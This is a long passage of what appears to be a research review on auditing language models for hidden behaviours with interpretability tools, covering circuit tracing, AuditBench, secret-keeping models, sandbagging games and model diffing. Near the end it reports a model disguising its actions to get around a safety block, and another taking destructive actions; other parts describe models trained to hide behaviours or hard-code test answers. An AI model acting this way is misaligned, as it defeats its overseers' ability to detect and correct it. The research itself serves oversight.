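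Circuit tracing leaves more of the model's computation unexplained on unusual prompts, which auditors have good reason to use. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a partly scrambled request to write malware, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular positions, though they include the information that attention moves between positions. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the option and leaves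 out how the model identified 1945 as correct. If a model's secret loyalty works through attention, its graph could similarly leave out why the model attended where it did.

A graph of active features also leaves out inactive ones, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. When the model invents an answer, the graph doesn't show what switched these features off. It could miss a suppressed feature for admitting a hidden goal in the same way.

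Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they disguised a dangerous request as the first letters of several words. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused, and the graph didn't show why it hadn't refused earlier. The researchers filled this gap by going back to a search for individual features related to refusal, which turned up two that were only weakly active. Activating a feature for the full request, rather than the single word, could make the model refuse at once.

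It is also uncertain how closely the substitute follows the original model's steps. Across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* describes a toy model in which a cross-layer transcoder gave the correct output but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, because the sparsity penalty favoured fewer active features. In principle, a direct connection like the one from Dallas to Austin could be an artefact of this kind.

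These gaps matter most when an auditor finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a safety problem, so graphs that show no problem should reassure an auditor only slightly.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes the usual tests may not be the only explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. Given text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

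Each of the two circuits solved the task perfectly when everything else was switched off. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, which is 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either. Choosing connections at random would give about 46 shared connections. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections. When they excluded any one of these three, they could still find another good circuit.

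The second circuit works on its own, but it doesn't take over when the first is missing. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, the rest of the model got only 46 per cent of the answers right, about what it would get by guessing, even though it still contained 93 per cent of the second circuit. Presumably the other active parts of the model interfere with the second circuit.

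Chen and colleagues think that the model spreads the task over many overlapping mechanisms. Another possibility is that the search constructs some of these circuits. With about 32,500 connections to choose from, an optimiser may be able to find a combination that solves a simple task even if the model never uses it that way. In either case, an auditor shouldn't describe a circuit as the mechanism for a behaviour just because it reproduces the behaviour.

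These circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks that the search selects for a task. Attribution graphs measure influence between features on one prompt, so the finding doesn't carry over to them directly. But they have a similar problem, because ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce very different explanations of the same behaviour.

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions, which suggests that Llama 3.1 8B handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A researcher could not tell from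 those scores that it contained two mechanisms.

The same thing may happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one model, the faithfulness of a circuit for naming the object in the first box fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box. Before looking for circuits, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

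An auditor who traces one deceptive answer should therefore be careful about applying the result to others. Averaging over a hundred deceptive answers is also risky, since it could blend several ways of deceiving into one circuit that looks faithful to all of them.

### Whether to start with simple methods

Some researchers doubt that finding a model's full mechanisms is worth the effort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's chain of thought. It recommends more complicated methods only after these have failed.

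*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detects that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda also thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

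Lindsey and colleagues argue for circuit tracing because simple methods mostly test ideas that researchers already have. Finding the right idea may be the hard part, especially with more capable models, and every wrong guess requires another test. They say that many of their results surprised them. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended in that word, and these features influenced how it wrote the line. The researchers admit that surprise is subjective and that they didn't write down their predictions beforehand.

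Another of their examples is closer to an audit. The researchers asked the model to work out a cosine that it couldn't calculate and told it what answer a person had got. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the person's answer. That is a real finding about hidden reasoning, but the researchers expected something of the sort, and they also confirmed it by changing the suggested answer and seeing the model's answer change to match. An auditor with the same suspicion could have run that test without looking inside the model.

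One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a reasonable defence of long-term research, but it is less useful to an auditor who has a week to examine a model.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to using interpretability tools while judging them only by whether a chosen measure improves. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure. This objection has some merit, since unrelated features improved the measure about as much as the relevant one when Llama was told to do badly on purpose. But comparing the features, which is also a simple method, was enough to expose the problem.

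In the hidden-goal case, once the researchers had a feature for the biases, counting how often it was active in 100 dialogues was enough to show that it was part of the assistant's character. The graphs showed that the chocolate came mostly from a separate habit, which neither the count nor the suppression test had revealed. An auditor who only needed to know whether the model had a suspicious preoccupation could have stopped at the count. A developer who wanted to train the behaviour away would have had good reason to do the extra work of making the graphs.

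## Results from audits with known answers and from released models

Researchers can measure how often a search finds a hidden behaviour only if they know what the behaviour is. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. Planted-behaviour models avoid this problem because the researchers train the behaviour into the model themselves. They then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditor's conclusion with the behaviour they trained.

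### How to score an audit

The basic score is the share of attempts in which the auditor gives the right answer. To measure what a tool adds, researchers run the same auditor with and without it and subtract one score from the other.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how much the auditor knows at the start. An auditor who knows that the secret is the user's gender will be right half the time by guessing at random. An auditor who knows only that the model has some strange behaviour will rarely guess it by luck, although having several guesses makes this more likely.

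The researchers also have to check that the training worked. Cywiński and colleagues gave each of their models a task that it could do well only by using its secret. The models did about as well as the original models with the secret written in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each AuditBench model on 50 scenarios meant to bring out its behaviour and 50 other prompts meant to make it confess.

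Training can also introduce unintended behaviours. In about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked from their first set of audits, the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who reported the invented messages would have found a real fault but received no credit for it.

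### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret. The first model assumes its user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The second plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without ever using it. The third receives an ordinary request along with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows the instruction, which might be to reply in Polish, but never reveals it.

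Each auditor was a language model much smaller than the one it audited. Gemma 3 4B guessed the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers chose because it can't read Base64, guessed the encoded instruction. In each trial, the researchers gave the auditor one prompt, one reply and the output of one tool, and told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

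The internal evidence came from a middle layer. Some auditors received the tokens that ranked highest by logit lens or cosine similarity. Others received SAE features ranked by the density-discounted score and shown either as labels or as the tokens closest to each feature's direction.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the SAEs made the auditor more successful in most settings. Tokens helped more than labels, which Cywiński and colleagues suggest is because the secrets they tested are so specific. If "gold" is in the list of tokens, the auditor has the answer, whereas a label about precious metals would leave several possible words. Tokens might not have the same advantage for a behaviour such as flattery, which no single word identifies.

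The researchers also took the same kinds of evidence from the original models, before they had learned any secrets. This evidence didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. The original model's internals did not help the auditor guess the secret word, which is useful to know because a hint about a shiny yellow metal could make almost any model represent "gold".

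The internal evidence was less useful when the prompts tried to make the model reveal its secret. It still helped with the gender and the encoded instruction, but hardly any method worked on the secret word. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. Searching the activations from a refusal may therefore be a poor way to find the secret, even though asking about it is an obvious way to start an audit.

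Black-box methods did best overall. The most successful ones had the model continue text that someone else had started, and they let the auditor identify the gender or the instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. They did worse on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that word.

The internal tools looked much better on the word game in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers had not yet added unrelated conversations to the training data, so the narrow training left traces of the secret word. A similar choice of training data could easily change the results of other audits of models with planted behaviours.

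The study also artificially limited the auditors to a single exchange. A person who could talk to the model for an hour might guess the word from its hints. The study is good evidence that the tools can extract a secret from activations, but weaker evidence about whether an auditor who can ask follow-up questions would need them.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench gives the auditor more freedom and a harder task. The auditing agent, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, can hold long conversations with the model it is auditing. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct.

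The 56 models combine the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of teaching the model to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half the models with conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half with 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. To teach concealment, they trained some models to imitate replies that don't reveal the behaviour. They trained the others with a method called KTO, which also penalises replies that do reveal it.

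The agent worked in 13 configurations. In one it could only chat with the model, and in each of the others it also had one tool. It made 16 attempts at every model, or 896 attempts per configuration. Those attempts cover only 14 behaviours, so a tool that lets the agent always find one behaviour it would otherwise never find raises its success rate by about seven percentage points.

With only the chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. In it, a helper model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives the suspect model's responses. Two similar tools scored 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Without the helper model, the three techniques scored about the same as the chat alone, so much of the benefit came from automating the writing of inputs.

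The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The other white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language, and two kinds of steering. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, each beating the chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3 per cent.

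The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the suspect model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating replies | 6.7 points better than chat alone |
| Conversations | Imitating replies | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

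White-box tools would have looked fairly promising in an evaluation that used only the models in the first row. Models trained on documents may be easier to audit because the documents leave a strong trace. The most successful black-box tool was especially good at exploiting this trace, and succeeded on more than 80 per cent of its attempts at these models. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

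The benchmark tests particular versions of each tool. A better way of selecting features might have helped the agent more, so the researchers' selection method is worth examining.

### How the two searches selected their evidence

Both tools gave the agent a prepared report on the suspect model's activations at layer 50 for the 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not refine the search.

For the SAE report, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the strongest features at each token, remove those that seemed to be about syntax, and rate from 0 to 1 how well the rest fitted together. They discarded positions that scored below 0.4, a threshold they chose by testing several values on 12 of the models. A lower threshold let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too many useful positions.

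This procedure favours features that are strong and share a theme, but neither property makes a feature suspicious. On the prompt "What is your goal?", features for AI assistants and their purposes would probably be strong and share a theme in any chat model. Discounting common features, as Cywiński and colleagues did, or comparing the results with those from the original Llama model would probably have filtered out many of them.

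The logit-lens report kept positions where the tokens at layer 50 differed greatly from the model's final prediction. The measure was KL divergence, which can be written as

KL = Σ p₅₀(t) ln(p₅₀(t) / p_final(t))

where p₅₀(t) is the probability of token t according to the logit lens at layer 50, p_final(t) is its probability at the end, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two predictions are identical, the result is zero. The researchers kept positions with a value above 12. With natural logarithms, a value of 12 means that the tokens favoured at layer 50 are typically more than 100,000 times less likely in the final prediction.

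This rule is appealing because it searches for words the model represents but isn't about to output. However, representational drift can also produce a large difference, so the rule can't distinguish a suppressed secret from a meaningless list of tokens.

Both tools also read activations on the prompts, but the relevant features may become active only when the model replies. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a forum study, found a difference between the two when it measured only the assistant's responses. The difference disappeared when it averaged over whole conversations. The study was much smaller and used a different planted-behaviour model, but it suggests that the choice of token positions can decide whether a search finds anything.

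### A success and a failure with the same SAE

The best case for SAEs in AuditBench is a model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discusses specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with only the chat, and in 8 of 16 with the SAE report. The report contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

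This is a large improvement, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose the example because it was striking. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about once in 130 comparisons, and they made the comparison on 56 models. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the tool. I still expect the improvement to be mostly real, because the features are so closely related to the questions that exposed the bias.

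Some other tools also worked better than SAEs on this model. The agent reached the right answer in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the black-box tools that used helper models.

The failure involved a model that cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes a program that returns the expected answers to the known tests, which is called hard-coding, and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE report included a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding.

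The labels may partly explain why the two cases differed. The label about criticism of government suggested an opinion, so the agent could test for it by asking the model's opinion. The programming label gave only a topic, and a model can misbehave on programming problems in many ways. To discover this particular misbehavior, the agent had to think of giving the model a problem with no proper solution and then read the resulting program carefully.

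No white-box tool helped with another model, which gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A generic prompt doesn't indicate that the user is one of those researchers, so the relevant features may never have become active. Using a black-box tool that had the model write user messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from fictional Anthropic employees, which gave the agent the missing context.

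### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this problem, in which a tool produces relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. They also evaluated the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's outputs and made ten predictions. In another, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it.

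The second test is much easier than an audit. Somebody who knows that a model hard-codes test answers will immediately see why a programming feature matters. An auditor who doesn't know has to notice the feature among many others and think of the right explanation. Researchers who judge a search by looking for hits that match a known answer can therefore badly overestimate how useful it would be in an audit.

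In two-thirds of the attempts where agents had a tool for making the model continue ordinary text, they never used it. This helps explain why the versions with a helper model did so much better.

Other tools distract the agent. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations, had a similar effect. Agents given the summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with only the chat. They found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with the chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts, compared with 60.

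A long list of irrelevant features could distract an agent in the same way. A stronger agent might cope better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what an experienced researcher could do with the same SAE.

There is less evidence about human auditors. The three successful teams in Anthropic's *Auditing Hidden Objectives* had the model's training data, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone. A fourth team did not find the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately underperform. The researchers tried SAEs only after learning the answers, and they weren't sure the features would have helped beforehand.

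### Comparing a model with a panel of others

One way to shorten the list of hits is to remove whatever the suspect model shares with other models. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) do this with what they call a reference feature atlas, a dictionary of 65,536 features that four models share.

The four models read the same text, and a single encoder turns their activations into one list of feature strengths z. Each model has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild that model's activations from the list. To audit a new model, the researchers leave the dictionary unchanged and fit only a new decoder D. They then calculate

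r = h − D z

where h is the new model's activation and r is the part that the shared features can't explain. Finally, they train a small SAE on r. If the new model has an unusual preoccupation, it should be easier to find there, because most of the ordinary features are gone.

Wu and Che tested this on 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models. They trained each model to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the planted objective than on control answers. A feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs they report. On the Mistral models, the best relevant feature had an average rank of 12 with an ordinary SAE and 9 with a dictionary shared with one other model.

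The ranking depends on answers that the researchers already knew were about the dessert or the astronomy, so it measures how clearly a dictionary represents a known objective. A real auditor would first have to find text that brings the objective out. The practical difference is also modest, because an auditor who read the top 20 features would usually find the right one with any of the three methods.

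The atlas may also have benefited from its training data. For one of the dessert models, its small SAE trained on about 17,000 token positions, more than half of them from answers to prompts that led the model to promote the dessert. The ordinary SAE trained on 400 million tokens. If those tokens were mostly general text, training favored learning a dessert feature much more strongly in the small SAE, regardless of what the atlas removed.

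Extending the atlas to a new model takes only a linear fit and a few hundred transcripts. But someone has to train the shared dictionary first, and the auditor has to run the panel models as well as the suspect model. The atlas is also designed to treat whatever the panel models have in common as normal, so it misses any fault they all share.

Wu and Che then steered against the six features that best distinguished the planted objective. The models still showed the objective in 58.8 per cent of answers at a steering strength of 14, but in only 5 per cent at 15 and none at 16. The features clearly affect the behaviour, though the sudden drop could partly reflect damage to the answers, and Wu and Che acknowledge that steering can make answers generic. The control answers never mentioned the objectives at any strength, but they hadn't mentioned them before steering either.

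### Comparing only the answers

An auditor who has two versions of a model may not need either one's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between the models' answers. The first is a version of Jiang and colleagues' method, in which a separate model with an SAE reads the answers. In the second, a language model reads pairs of answers, lists the differences and groups the ones that recur.

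They collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts and tested the proposed differences on another 500. For each difference, they measured

frequency = share of prompts where the difference appears

accuracy = share of those cases where it points to the right model

The two methods scored similarly on both measures. The language model tended to describe behaviours, while the SAE method more often described particular words or symbols.

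On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found that the model gave harmful advice. The harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent as a difference but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of 500 prompts). Perfectly reliable evidence can therefore be easy to miss in a small sample. Only the language model detected that the trained model's answers had become far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

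Neither method found the secret of the gender model from Cywiński and colleagues' study. They detected that its answers were shorter and sometimes broken, but this was a side effect of training. Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that the assumption about gender never appeared explicitly in the answers. Few of the prompts called for it.

Internal evidence should be useful in a case like this, and it was in Cywiński and colleagues' study. But their auditor knew that the secret was about gender and saw prompts chosen to make gender relevant. The two studies don't show whether an auditor with access to the internals would have found the secret from ordinary user prompts without knowing its topic.

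### Searches on released models

With a released model, nobody can look up the right answer, so a finding is only as good as the checks behind it. Some are easy to check. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the SAE method reported that the newer preview used more vertical bars and hyphens. These are the symbols that make up tables in a common text format. The researchers counted the tables and found them in 13.9 per cent of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version. (This was a search of the answers, not of Gemini's internals.)

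Wu and Che searched the internals of Qwen 2.5 for political framing. They compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones and looked for features outside the shared atlas. They found a group related to emergency powers, media restrictions during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. On the prompts they selected for the next test, the model always refused one set of political questions and always answered another with a law-and-order framing. Steering against the features reduced the refusal rate to 64 per cent and the rate of law-and-order framing to 42 per cent.

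The steering had almost no effect on 100 control prompts about subjects such as maths, recipes and the weather. Those prompts are too far from politics to show whether the steering would also change unrelated political answers. The researchers have withheld the political prompts, partly for their collaborators' safety, which makes the finding harder for others to check. They also stress that the finding depends on which models were in the panel. If the panel had included models with similar training, the shared dictionary might have absorbed the same features.

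Developers have also used feature searches on their own models before release. They report some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs among the practical tools the company tried in its alignment assessment.

Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations on a large number of transcripts from reinforcement learning. This kind of monitoring uses features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and reward hacking. It can cover far more transcripts than a person could read, but the choice of concepts limits what it can find.

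The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also describes rare cases in which earlier versions of the model broke rules and tried to avoid detection. In one, a safety system stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising its actions. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic concluded that the model was aware of its deception, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

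The features support that interpretation, but they might only be responding to the topic of concealment, which was already present in these episodes. It would help to compare them with cases where the model meets the same block and accepts it. If the concealment features are much weaker in those cases, the topic alone is a less likely explanation.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that features for transgression made a destructive action more likely at moderate strength but led the model to refuse at high strength. An auditor who tried only a high strength could conclude that these features prevent bad behaviour. The summary also reports that features for positive emotions became more active over the five actions before a destructive one, and that positive emotions reduced deliberation. A search for "deception" or "sabotage" would probably not have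 returned the features for positive emotions.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the later Mythos 5. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the company's interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The behaviour was visible without any search, and the internal evidence helped to interpret it. AuditBench measures a different task, which is finding a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

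### No direct comparison with circuit tracing

No published study appears to have scored word search and circuit tracing on the same audits. None of the 13 configurations in AuditBench includes circuit tracing, and neither does Cywiński and colleagues' comparison. Anthropic used both features and attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, but their use on one model doesn't show which method finds hidden behaviours more often.

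A researcher could use AuditBench to compare feature search with circuit tracing, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and the auditing agent. The same agent could be given either tool, with the same limits on time and computing. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which would take less computing to trace than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Tracing through neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, would avoid training a new transcoder for every model.

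The agent would still have to choose which prompts to trace. If it used a feature search to choose them, the comparison should include a third condition with both tools, because tracing might help little on its own but much more once the search has found a promising prompt. The hidden-goal graph suggests this could happen, but the researchers who made it already knew the goal.
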